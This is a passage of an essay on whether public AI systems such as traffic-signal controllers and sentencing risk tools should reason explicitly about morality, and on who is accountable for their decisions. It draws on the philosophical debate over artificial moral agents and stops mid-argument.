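# Explicit moral reasoning in AI systems for public decisions, and who answers for it

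## What explicit moral reasoning means in a public AI system

An AI system uses explicit moral reasoning when it reaches a recommendation or decision using moral considerations represented within it. These can be rules, duties, reasons or numerical weights, as long as the output depends on them. Very little government software works like this. Most of it predicts an outcome, applies a rule or minimises some quantity, and someone has already settled the moral questions, often without noticing. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that took shape in the mid-2000s, study whether machines could settle such questions themselves and whether anyone should let them. A public body faces narrower questions. For one kind of decision, which it may make many thousands of times, it needs to know what the machine should take into account and who answers for the result.

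In 2013, an adaptive signal system called Surtrac controlled the lights at a junction in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh. For much of the day, about 1,800 vehicles an hour passed through, and pedestrians pressed the crossing button about ten times an hour. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes the system's basic task as finding the schedule with the least total delay for vehicles. This is a good engineering description, but it leaves out pedestrians. Counting each second of their delay equally with a second of a driver's would change little. Serving one crossing request takes 39 seconds. With a vehicle arriving every two seconds, the interruption delays about twenty vehicles by about twenty seconds each, for a total of nearly 400 vehicle-seconds, or more if the time to clear the queue is included. One pedestrian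 would have to wait over six minutes to accumulate the same delay.

The engineers also accepted that, for pedestrians, waits should have a reasonable upper limit, and they added a procedure that answers a pedestrian call when it will disrupt the main flow least. But minimising total delay and capping each wait are different moral principles, because many small delays can outweigh one person's long wait in a total, whereas a cap protects that person whatever the total. Even the count of button presses is less neutral than it looks. The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking* notes that a hundred people pressing the button bring the green no sooner than one.

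Suppose a judge has to sentence a man for burglary, and the file contains a score from a risk tool such as COMPAS that puts him in the high band. In technical terms, the score might be an estimate of the probability that a person with his record will be arrested again within two years. Even if the estimate is accurate, a judge who adds a year because of it makes the man serve that year because of what other people of similar age and record did. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, opens with a defendant in much this position. A system has rated him likely to miss his court date "based on the behavior of others like him", although he fully intends to turn up. People who agree on every fact in the file can still disagree about whether a sentence may depend on a forecast or only on what the offender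 did and how culpable he was, and a better forecast would not settle that disagreement.

### Moor's four levels

Writers on machine ethics usually describe how far a machine deals with a choice of this kind by starting from a scale that the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A fixed-time traffic light is a public example, since it makes people wait but has no means of judging whether they should. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes these lights as the oldest type of electric signal, running on a schedule based on manual car counts.

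An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor mentions cash machines, which must pay out the right sum. Another example is the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet. This separate piece of hardware overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition and sets every light flashing, so that a fault cannot give green to two conflicting streams of traffic, according to MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from the regional council for Kansas City. In Texas the lights should all flash red, according to the state transport department's guidance in TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*. The monitor saves lives, but it contains no representation of lives or of the reasons for protecting them.

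Moor is most interested in explicit ethical agents, which can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles, so that they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". His public-sector example is disaster relief. He called the human effort after Hurricane Katrina "dangerously incompetent" and imagined a system that would track supplies and needs, then decide whom to help first. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, use Moor's comparison with chess to explain what such an agent requires. A chess program has a representation of the board, a list of legal moves and a way to calculate a good one. An explicit ethical agent needs representations of the situation and of some ethical rules, norms or virtues, and a way to reach a judgment from them. *ApplE* (2025) offers one possible format, a knowledge graph of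 applied ethics that a program can query. Its designers say that an AI built on it would be an explicit agent in Moor's sense.

A full ethical agent, such as the judge in the courtroom, does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. No public body can buy a machine that is a full ethical agent, and Moor thought research on explicit agents could go ahead without settling whether such a machine is possible.

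For someone commissioning a system, the line between implicit and explicit matters most, and it is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree", and he allowed for agents that act as if they had general principles. Surtrac is hard to classify because minimising the sum of everyone's delay has the structure of a utilitarian calculation, yet Xie and colleagues treat the junction as a single-machine scheduling problem, like one in a factory, and the code would run just as well if the vehicles were parcels. Formosa and Ryan classify a driverless car as explicit, though crude, if it swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness and maximising happiness is right. The car's arithmetic is simpler than Surtrac's, but its designers included the quantity as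 a moral one. A workable test for a public body is whether an inspector could find out which consideration outweighed which in a given case, and could change that ranking without rebuilding everything else.

Formosa and Ryan use the term "artificial moral agent" only for systems at the explicit level or above, which make moral judgments without real-time human input. A system at the explicit level need not be conscious to qualify, and the term does not imply that a system is blameworthy. Whether anyone should build such agents is a separate dispute. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds it dubious to infer a need for machine ethics from the fact that machines act in ethically relevant ways.

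Explicit agents also differ in range. Formosa and Ryan split Moor's third level into 3a, for domain-specific systems, and 3b, for general-purpose ones, with many cases in between. Their early examples are both domain-specific. Ronald Arkin's Ethical Governor deals with the ethics of war and could not advise a family doctor on privacy, while MedEthEx, by Michael and Susan Anderson, was built for medical dilemmas of that kind. A 3b system could handle almost any moral situation, including those it wasn't designed for. Sentencing support and signal control belong at 3a, close to what the philosopher Joris Graff calls functionally moral systems, which reliably do the right thing in some range of situations without being full moral agents. Formosa and Ryan judged that engineers could already build basic 3a systems but that 3b was some way off. Language models have since made the distinction less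 clear, because they can state moral reasons on any subject. "Domain-specific" therefore describes a limit that the deploying body sets, as well as a limit of ability.

### Prediction, legal rule and moral weighing

People probably confuse risk scores, rule engines and systems that weigh moral considerations because all three can lead to the same kind of output, such as a recommended criminal sentence or a change of traffic lights.

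A risk score estimates how likely an event is but does not settle what to do about it. Someone also chose which event to predict (arrest or conviction, any offence or only violent ones), over what period, and from whose histories. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) sets out to make such choices and assumptions explicit, because people who rely on predictions often make them without stating them.

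The cut-off is the clearest case. Let *p* be the probability that a person will reoffend, *H* the harm if the court releases someone who does, and *W* the wrong of confining someone who would not have. On this simple reckoning, confinement is the better option when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, so the break-even probability is *W*/(*W* + *H*). A cut-off of 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad. A cut-off of 20 per cent treats releasing someone who reoffends as four times as bad as confining someone who would not have, and accepts, at the margin, four needless confinements to prevent one person's reoffending. Whoever chose that figure made a moral judgement about punishment, though the documentation may well list it as a calibration setting. The code at least records the figure, whereas a judge's private threshold is much harder to discover. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Discrimination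 in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that the specificity of algorithms can make trade-offs among competing values transparent, given the right safeguards.

A rule engine applies law or policy that people have already written down, such as the conditions for a benefit. The legislature makes most of the moral choices, but legal text rarely settles everything the code must specify. Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and two co-authors asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, which are about as clear as law gets. As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics recounts, each programmer independently wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets, using a sensor's record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Even this simple rule needed "unexpected consideration", in Robohub's summary. For example, a program must specify whether one mile an hour over the limit is a violation,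 and whether ten minutes over it is one offence or one for every reading. Police officers have discretion, the authority to use their judgment where rules do not settle a case, but a programmer has to answer such questions in advance for everybody. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that programmers who do so in effect usurp the authority to define policy.

They also retell a case from a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. The software could apply its rules correctly to that entry and still defeat their purpose. Explicit moral reasoning would not prevent this error by itself, since a system that weighed need carefully would also have gone wrong on the same entry.

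Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish a further type from these: software that learns to reproduce people's informal judgments, as essay-grading programs do. A model trained on past sentencing decisions would in some sense contain the courts' moral weighing, including their prejudices, but nobody could point to where remorse counted for less than harm. Formosa and Ryan accept that a neural network trained on ethical data could count as an explicit agent. This seems too generous for a public body that must give reasons, because unless someone can recover the considerations behind the output, it is a prediction of what judges would have done.

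A system that reasons explicitly starts from the considerations that bear on a decision. In sentencing, these might include the harm done, the offender's culpability, remorse, parity with similar cases and the effect on children at home, with a statement of which way each one counts and some account of which override others. At the junction, they might be drivers' delay, pedestrians' delay with its own weight, a cap on any one person's wait, and priority for a full bus. The output can then include the reasons for it, such as that the green light ran eight seconds longer because of the bus and the pedestrian's wait stayed under the cap. Somebody still had to choose the weights and may have chosen badly, but a court or a city council can find the choice and overrule it.

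### Who decides and who answers

Explicit moral reasoning can be present or absent in both decision support and automated decisions. In decision support, the system advises an official, who makes the decision. An automated decision takes effect without an official deciding the individual case.

Like Surtrac, Google's Project Green Light deals with signal timing, but it leaves the decision to people. It infers current timings from phone movements and recommends changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another, which city engineers accept or refuse. The system was live in 18 cities by May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), and Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* reported that a Vancouver pilot began in July 2026. Scientific American found that the system optimised only for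 fewer stops by private vehicles. Engineers in Manchester often ignored its advice because they had deliberately set many lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets.

The City of Boston also described its system in technical terms, announcing a cut of up to 33 per cent in unnecessary stops at certain congested junctions. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, explains that its engineers weigh a trade-off the AI system does not consider. A longer signal cycle near a train station might improve traffic flow, but it would keep pedestrians waiting on a street where they are the main users. The city reversed the changes at about a third of the locations where it had made them, because they brought no improvement or had negative effects. In decision support, an official can still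 take account of something the software omits, provided the official notices it and has the time. An automated decision will leave out whatever the designers left out until somebody revises the system.

When a decision goes wrong, the person responsible and the person accountable may be different. A person is responsible if others can rightly praise or blame them for the result, or require them to correct it. A person is accountable if they have a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Suppose a contractor's programmer chooses 20 per cent as the cut-off for "high risk". The programmer bears some responsibility for the resulting court sentences but may never have to explain the figure to anyone. The head of the court service, who had never heard of the figure, must explain it to a legislative committee. A government can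 create accountability by naming in advance the office that must answer, but it cannot make someone blameworthy by rule, because blame depends on what the person knew and could control.

The machine is a poor candidate for either. Moor would hold a robot that lacks full ethical agency causally responsible for what it does, which in practice means that someone repairs or reprograms it. But software makes the responsible people harder to find. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that it tends to disperse accountability, because the decision seems to come from no one. At the Pittsburgh junction, the engineers decided in advance which delays the schedule would count, and the city decided to let it run the lights, but no official decided that a particular pedestrian should stand through a particular green.

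## Deciding whether a public system should reason about morality

A city buying a traffic signal controller can ask the supplier to build in moral considerations, or it can ask only for a safe machine and leave morality to people. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes the best-known argument for the second option. Machine ethicists had claimed, among other things, that artificial moral agents are inevitable, would prevent harm, would win public trust, and would reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected all of these reasons. They were thinking mostly of robots in hospitals, homes and armies, and their arguments apply to very different degrees at a junction and in a courtroom.

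### A moral setting without a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a system can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could injure a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech associated with heart attacks. It gives the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Someone's life may depend on the call, yet the moral role stays with the operator, and they see no reason why it must ever pass to the machine.

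A risk score in a sentencing file seems to be the same arrangement, since the tool estimates the risk and the judge decides the sentence. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey of the debate by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, cites the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, hospital triage tools and driverless cars when setting out the argument that machines in such settings must become moral agents. If the Corti distinction is sound, that conclusion does not follow for a tool that only informs a judge.

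But Corti still depends on a moral judgement, because somebody has to set the level of risk at which it alerts the operator. The break-even calculation used for confinement applies here too. If missing a heart attack is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alert whenever the probability of a heart attack is above about 2 per cent. If it is only ten times as bad, the threshold is about 9 per cent. A caller at 5 per cent gets an alert under the first setting but not the second, and a busy operator may never think about the difference. So even if a public body accepts that the machine has no moral role, it would be wrong to conclude that the software contains no moral choice.

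*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers the critique reason by reason, with most of the eight authors writing separately. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, thinks the Corti example proves little because Corti is not autonomous. He argues that if a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, fully automating the task also hands over a moral role. Society can forbid the automation, automate the task and ignore its moral side, or build a machine that takes the moral side into account. A police officer who waved cars through for five minutes while a crowd stood at the kerb would be making a moral choice, and a signal on a fixed schedule can make the same crowd wait. Cities automated that task long ago, mostly by ignoring its moral side, while all three options are still open for sentencing.

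None of this makes artificial moral agents inevitable. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that machines face moral decisions only after people choose to put them where such decisions arise. Reiter and colleagues report that critics find the inevitability argument too deterministic, and they cite prohibitions on lethal autonomous weapons as evidence that policy can redirect a technology. A legislature with the power to ban automated sentencing therefore cannot credibly claim that it had no choice but to allow it.

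### Safe machines and the call for a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or by limiting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Even an unpredictable machine can be harmless in a restricted setting. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not predict its next move, but it could only make moves in Go.

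Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, argues that some future general-purpose machine would need moral reasoning, but he agrees with the critics that narrow machines do not. In a limited domain, programmers can use ethical principles to work out the right response to each set of facts, then write rules of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". The machine needs only these rules. Rosas thinks that even a Corti reliable enough to send ambulances by itself would not need to reason about ethics. His argument is a problem for anyone proposing explicit moral reasoning in government, where the systems are supposed to be narrow.

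The critics also object to the word "moral". They borrow the roboticist Noel Sharkey's description of it as a "linguistic 'trojan horse'", which brings in human concepts that play no part in how the machine works and encourages users to believe that it cares about them. They advise calling such machines safe robots. A defendant is unlikely to believe that sentencing software cares, but a judge might well treat advice from an "ethical" system as if someone had already checked its ethics. Fossa answers with the case of a care robot that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind after she decides to stop eating. The robot is safe because it doesn't hurt her, but something is still wrong that the word "safe" cannot express. A city can avoid this dispute by specifying the weight given to pedestrian delay and leaving the word "moral" out of the contract.

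Van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium on commercial robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", so that academics could study them while the public was protected. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield called this premature, because explicit ethical agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. He wanted public consultation before any were sold, and then stricter testing and oversight than for ordinary robots. His point about prototypes has aged, since companies now sell language models that give moral reasons on request. Formosa and Ryan rejected blanket positions on either side and wanted people to decide by context. Few others have taken a firm side. Of ten papers published between 2017 and 2024, Reiter and colleagues counted one that openly favoured developing such agents, two that were clearly against, and seven in between.

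The proposal has a flaw for public bodies that these replies do not mention. It applies only to machines that suppliers say can reason ethically. A supplier could therefore go on selling a controller that trades one person's wait against another's as a scheduling problem, but might have to withdraw a version that gave pedestrians a published weight and was described as fair. Requiring suppliers to document any ethical claim they make would deal with misleading labels without favouring suppliers that don't mention ethics.

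### Where safety runs out

Formosa and Ryan accept that a toaster only has to be safe, but they argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of case. The first is where a machine lets harm happen by doing nothing. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not try to rescue someone who falls in. The second is where a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a triage robot with too little medicine has to put one patient before another. The third is where safety conflicts with some other value. A robot designed only for safety would keep pressing a patient to take medicine that the patient has chosen to refuse.

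A traffic-light controller can cause harm through inaction. If an elderly woman is still on the crossing when the lights are due to change, and the controller does not extend her time, it releases traffic towards her. A sensor that keeps the drivers' light red until the crossing is clear solves this problem, much as a sensor does in a lift door, so the critics are right in this case.

Conflicts between one person's safety and another's are harder. Suppose the queue on an exit ramp has almost reached the motorway, where a fast driver could run into the back of it. A longer green would clear the queue, but people have been waiting two minutes to cross and some of them will soon step out on red. Sensor data can't settle this, because each option puts somebody at risk. Every timing plan also involves a conflict between safety and other values. A junction with all its lights permanently red would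 have very few collisions if drivers obeyed, but nobody could drive through it.

In sentencing, it is hard to say what a safe tool would be. While the offender is in prison, the longest lawful term is usually the safest for the public, though perhaps not for the offender. A judge who passes a shorter sentence does so for reasons other than safety, such as proportion, mercy, or the offender's two children at home. The argument that it is enough for machines to be safe therefore has almost no bearing on sentencing. This shows that someone must weigh these reasons, but not that the tool must, since the judge already does.

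### A few seconds at a junction, a few weeks in court

Formosa and Ryan think a machine should judge only when safety alone isn't enough and handing the judgment to a person is impossible, too inefficient, too slow, or for some other reason unnecessary or inappropriate. The last part is so loose that it could justify almost any automated judgment, and a minister who wanted automated courts could probably cite some inefficiency. Read strictly, though, the condition separates the two cases well.

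A city with 500 signalled junctions on a 90-second cycle runs 480,000 cycles a day. A police officer can direct traffic at one junction, but covering all 500 around the clock would take about 2,500 officers. In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) argue in general terms for building ethics into systems that operate too fast for people to supervise. They contrast the "slow responsibility" of conscious human agents with the "fast responsiveness" of machines, and they warn that keeping a person in the loop raises problems of scale, cost and bias. They also suggest that other AI systems could monitor such a system and alert human operators.

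The need for speed supports letting a machine apply moral priorities at a junction, but not letting it choose them. The controller has only a few seconds to work out how many people are waiting, for how long, and whether the bus is full, while the council can take a year to decide how much a minute of a pedestrian's time should count. In an example from Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues, a trading system maximises profit subject to ethical clauses about where the capital comes from and where it goes. Similarly, a signal controller could minimise weighted delay subject to a cap on anybody's wait.

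Sison and Redín reply that people can prevent all three of Formosa and Ryan's cases from arising. A safety rule could tell people not to stand between a robot and the river, a separate machine could do the rescuing, and the law could require a human decision wherever one person's safety competes with another's. Applying this approach to signals would mean hiring the 2,500 officers or removing the lights, and applying it to sentencing would mean keeping the judge.

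Courts can take time over a sentence. They often adjourn for weeks while a probation officer writes a report, and an extra hour's thought by the judge does no harm comparable to an hour's wait at a red light. Where a court has a long backlog, most of the delay is time spent in a queue, which more judges would shorten, so the backlog does not show that human judgment is too slow. Automated sentencing therefore fails the condition. Formosa and Ryan themselves say that when a decision is not urgent, machines could advise the people deliberating and leave the final decision to them. This allows for decision support, but it does not show that the advice should include moral considerations as well as facts and law. The reasons for including them have more to do with what a public body owes the people it governs.

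### Standards that the public can read

If a city writes down that a second of a pedestrian's waiting counts as much as two of a driver's, residents can read the figure, object to it at a meeting and get it changed, and every junction can follow the new figure that night. Susan and Michael Anderson, in their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, similarly insist that a robot's actions be justifiable by an explicit principle and the clear cases that led to it. They also consider consistency necessary for trust. Winfield doubted that ethical machines would raise public trust and noted that nobody had run the field trials. But a public body owes people its reasons even if giving them doesn't increase trust.

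Consistency is a more doubtful benefit. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that it is good for the public only if people know the moral truth in advance, because otherwise a machine may just be consistently wrong. Suppose everyone knew the right term for a certain kind of burglary. Judges give that term on average, but their sentences vary with a standard deviation of six months, while a tool's sentences are always four months too long. The mean squared error is 36 for the judges and 16 for the tool, so by this measure defendants do better with the tool. In general, a tool with a constant error *e* has a lower mean squared error than the judges when *e*² < *b*² + *s*², where *b* is the judges' average error and *s* is the standard deviation of their sentences.

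Across the whole caseload, the tool does worse than the judges, because their errors cancel out while the tool's add up. Over 10,000 sentences, the tool imposes 40,000 months, or more than 3,300 years, of undeserved imprisonment. A consistent error is easier to find than scattered ones, and one revision can remove it, provided somebody is looking. A city has the same problem if its software counts a crowd at a crossing as one press of the button, because the software will repeat that mistake outside every school.

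Part of the case for consistent sentencing holds even if we don't assume that everyone knows the right prison term. If two burglars have the same record and one gets twice as long as the other, the one with the longer term has a complaint, whatever the right term is. But giving them equal terms is no evidence that the term is right.

Writing a standard down can also make it look more exact than it is. At the Pittsburgh junction, serving one crossing request delayed drivers by a total of nearly 400 vehicle-seconds. If a second of a pedestrian's time counts for five of a driver's, one pedestrian's wait equals that delay after about 80 seconds. If it counts for ten, the wait equals the delay after about 40. Surveys can measure how much people dislike waiting, but not how much weight a city ought to give it, so choosing between five and ten is a political decision, even though the figure looks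 like a measurement. The danger is greater in sentencing, where an 11 per cent reduction for remorse suggests that remorse can be measured. It would be more honest to give a range and note whether the recommendation changes within it.

Explicit rules are also easier to tamper with. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code, and Winfield described such code as a single point of vulnerability. If someone set the pedestrian weight to zero, the signal would still appear to work. A city that makes the weight easy to change therefore has to control who can change it and record each change.

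### Moral disagreement

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also report the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's argument that, since people will never all agree on which ethical theory to program, there is no point in trying. Formosa and Ryan answer that people make hard moral decisions all the time despite disagreeing. They think disagreement affects how to build such a system but does not rule it out. Rosas adds that human rights declarations and democratic legal systems already provide a minimal consensus. The Andersons are stricter and would not let a machine act by itself in any domain where people have no consensus on the right behaviour.

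Sentencing clearly fails the Andersons' test, since people disagree about whether it should punish past crimes or prevent future ones. Traffic control fails it too. Drivers, bus passengers and parents at a school crossing want different things from the same lights, and engineers in Manchester and Boston have rejected software recommendations because they had other priorities. These disagreements are no reason to stop running the lights. A public body can act without agreement on the right answer if people accept its authority to decide. An elected council has that authority over traffic signals, although this doesn't settle whose values it should count.

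It is harder to tell who has authority in sentencing. The legislature sets maximum terms and may list the factors that matter, but it often deliberately leaves the judge to decide how to balance those factors. A supplier who assigns weights to them takes over a decision that the legislature gave to the judge. Somebody entitled to guide judges would have to approve the weights, and judges would still have to be free to depart from them.

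### Moral skill and practical wisdom

People who hand their moral reasoning to machines may become worse at it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take this worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor and connect it to Aristotle's view that people gain moral understanding through practice. Formosa and Ryan see it as a reason for caution about which tasks to hand over and how often, and they note that people could still exercise their moral skills in relationships, literature and even video games. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. Erica Neely points out that people who own calculators still do some of their own arithmetic.

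These are analogies, with no measurements of anyone's judgment before and after using a machine, and they are not very reassuring about judges. A calculator's owner chooses when to use it, but a judge with thirty cases to hear may feel there is no time to work without the tool. Sison and Redín doubt that practice on novels and virtual worlds is as good as practice on people, and judges probably learn to sentence mainly by sentencing. The skill at stake is moral sensitivity, the practical ability to see which features of a situation matter morally, and how. Judges also need it to notice when the tool's advice is wrong, so a court that relied on them to catch errors would be weakening its own safeguard. Deciding some cases without the tool would help judges keep this skill.

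In signal control, engineers could lose a different skill, their knowledge of why the timings are as they are, for instance that a slow junction is slow on purpose. They can't lose the skill of choosing each green light at 500 junctions, because no engineer has ever done that. An explicit list of priorities might preserve the reasons for the timings better than a timing plan whose author has retired.

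Sison and Redín's main objection would apply even if officials lost no skill. Following Aristotle, they hold that a moral act is voluntary, meaning that it begins in the agent's own will and the agent understands it. Whether the act is good depends on what the agent does, the intention behind it and the circumstances. Giving money to the poor, for example, is generous if the aim is to help them, but not if the aim is to be photographed for the newspaper. They argue that a machine can find the best means to an end it has been given, but cannot choose the end or depart from its rules when the situation calls for it. They conclude that it cannot have practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the virtue of judging well what to do in particular circumstances.

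Part of this case rests on a doctrine of the soul that Sison and Redín call empirically unverifiable, and no public body could base a purchasing decision on that. Some readers will also doubt that a system which learns from examples follows given rules in the sense the argument requires. Sison and Redín reply that such systems may be unpredictable but still cannot act outside their algorithms. There is a separate dispute about whether moral judgment can be put into rules at all, which affects how narrow the decision must be.

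A more useful part of their argument is Aristotle's distinction between making and acting. People judge a product by the result, but they judge an action partly by how and why somebody did it. A chair can be equally good whether a carpenter or a machine made it. The timing of a traffic light seems close to a product. When the waits are short and fairly shared, a pedestrian is no worse off if no wise person thought about her. A criminal sentence is at least partly an action. Suppose two judges each sentence a different burglar to eighteen months, one after thinking about the man and his offence, and the other by copying a figure from a screen. The second burglar serves the same time as the first, but he can fairly complain that nobody considered his case.

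This is a good argument against automated sentencing, but a weaker one against tools that support sentencing. Sison and Redín think AI can complement people's moral decision-making, for example by making information quicker and easier to share, and they welcome Formosa and Ryan's case-by-case approach. Their view rules out treating the tool's output as the judgment, since they hold that a machine that cannot take responsibility should not make one.

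### Hidden weights, fixed rules, officials or nothing

A public body that rejects explicit moral reasoning must still decide who waits and who goes to prison, so objections to such reasoning matter only to the extent that they favour another way of deciding. The worst alternative is a system that weighs these interests without stating how. A traffic-light controller that minimises total vehicle delay repeats its errors at every junction, just as an explicit system would, and its priorities are just as open to dispute. Its only advantage is that it may be harder to tamper with, and residents have no written reasoning to examine. A sentencing model trained on past cases is worse still, because nobody can tell which consideration to correct.

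Fixed rules like those Rosas describes are a much stronger alternative. A cap of 90 seconds on any pedestrian's wait is easy to publish, explain and check, and the controller can follow it without weighing anything. Rules become difficult to write when many facts interact. Three yes-or-no facts about a junction (a bus is waiting, someone has reached the cap, the queue is near the motorway) give eight combinations, and a committee could write a rule for each in an afternoon, but ten such facts about an offender give 1,024 combinations.

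Lawmakers can avoid this by ignoring most of the facts, as they do when they set a mandatory minimum sentence, but then some cases will be decided badly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car won't start because its breathalyser has detected the alcohol. They offer this as a warning about machines that judge how people may use them. Formosa and Ryan reply that the simple device is the one that cannot consider her situation, and ask whether it is really better than a machine that tries to. They have a point about the device, but a car that weighed excuses would also start for drunk drivers who had learned which ones worked. Explicit weights in sentencing would have the same weakness if anyone could get a shorter sentence by reciting the right words of remorse.

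Unaided officials can notice a fact that no designer foresaw, and a lawyer can argue with them in person. They also get tired, favour people like themselves and differ from one courtroom to the next, and the weight they give each consideration is as hidden as any in software. Winfield concluded from experiments with a simple ethical robot that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than people. In sentencing, therefore, a tool still has to do better than the unaided judge. A modest tool that finds comparable cases and calculates the legal range might bring much of the benefit of one that reasons explicitly about morality, without weighing anything. Officials cannot do the job at the junction, so the realistic choice there is between fixed rules and published weights within fixed limits. The weights are worth the extra complication where buses, crowds and queues often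 compete, but probably not at a quiet crossing.

A public body can also choose to have no system. A city can replace some signals with a roundabout or a crossing where pedestrians always have priority, so that drivers and pedestrians mostly work out among themselves who waits. A court can decline to buy a sentencing tool. Tonkens suggested that the money for artificial moral agents might do more good in health care or public education, and Formosa and Ryan replied that nobody expects every field of research to prove itself the best use of funds. That reply is reasonable for research, but a court service has a fixed budget. If a sentencing tool costs £1 million a year and a probation officer costs £50,000, the same money would pay for twenty officers to find out about the people awaiting sentence, including things the form does not cover.

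## Judging whether a decision is narrow enough

A probation officer who visits a burglar at home may learn that he stole to pay off a violent relative, a fact that no standard form would record. Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that facts like this keep AI systems from general moral competence. But he allows that a system might handle one limited kind of decision, so a public body needs a way to tell whether its decision is limited enough.

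### What a competent person notices

Graff asks whether a machine could be a functionally moral system and reliably do the right thing. For him, doing the right thing means choosing an acceptable option when other options are unacceptable. To be reliable, the system would have to choose well in situations it has not yet faced, as well as in those it has, because a good record could be due to luck.

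A "strong" system in Graff's sense would be general-purpose, and a "weak" one would be domain-specific, such as a system that distributes medical resources in one hospital. For even narrower systems the label stops being useful, and he doubts that it fits a thermostat. He assumes that people broadly agree on which options are acceptable, so the difficulties he raises would remain even if nobody disagreed about morality.

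His argument starts from what people need to act well. He draws on four philosophers influenced by Aristotle (John McDowell, David Wiggins, Martha Nussbaum and Stuart Hampshire), who hold that moral competence depends on moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing what matters. People learn it through guided practice, which Nussbaum compares to learning to play jazz. Moral sensitivity also resembles perception, since a considerate person often sees straight away that a remark has hurt someone.

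Most importantly for machines, these philosophers think that no finite set of rules can replace the skill. McDowell predicted that, however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically "would strike one as wrong". Nussbaum thinks this is because rules can only mention kinds of things that recur, while some of what matters is unique. For example, what someone owes an old friend depends partly on a history that only the two of them share.

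### Why rules and examples both fall short

Graff calls a system top-down if it follows rules written in advance. These rules have the form *F*₁, …, *F*ₙ → *A*, where each *F* is a type of morally relevant feature and *A* is an action. In his example, a care robot alerts the family if a patient refuses a medicine and going without it raises the risk of a lethal disease. Whether it should alert them depends on whether the patient is of sound mind and whether the family is overbearing, among other things. A programmer could add the condition that the family shows appropriate concern, but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people express in countless ways, including tone of voice and how often they visit.

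A nurse could make that judgment and tick a box. Graff sets such systems aside because the nurse has then done a crucial part of the moral work. This arrangement is fine for a public body, provided it recognises that the person filling in the form now needs the moral sensitivity and gives her somewhere to record what she sees. The assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems had no place on the form to say what mattered.

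People overlook things too, often because of bias. Graff replies that others can correct them. When a colleague points out what an official missed, the official may get better at noticing related things, whereas a top-down system gets one more rule for one more kind of case. This is a real advantage for people, but the new rule takes effect in every office the next morning, while the colleague has improved only one official.

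Bottom-up systems learn from examples. Neural networks, the most flexible kind, find patterns in raw data, so nobody has to list the relevant features beforehand. Graff objects, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many patterns. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2*n*, which gives 10 next, but it fits 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) equally well, which gives 34. Nearly everyone says 10 because people share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the common reactions and upbringing that make some continuations seem natural and others absurd. A network trained on labelled cases learns only which acts are wrong, without the reasons a child also learns from questions like "How would you feel if someone did that to you?"

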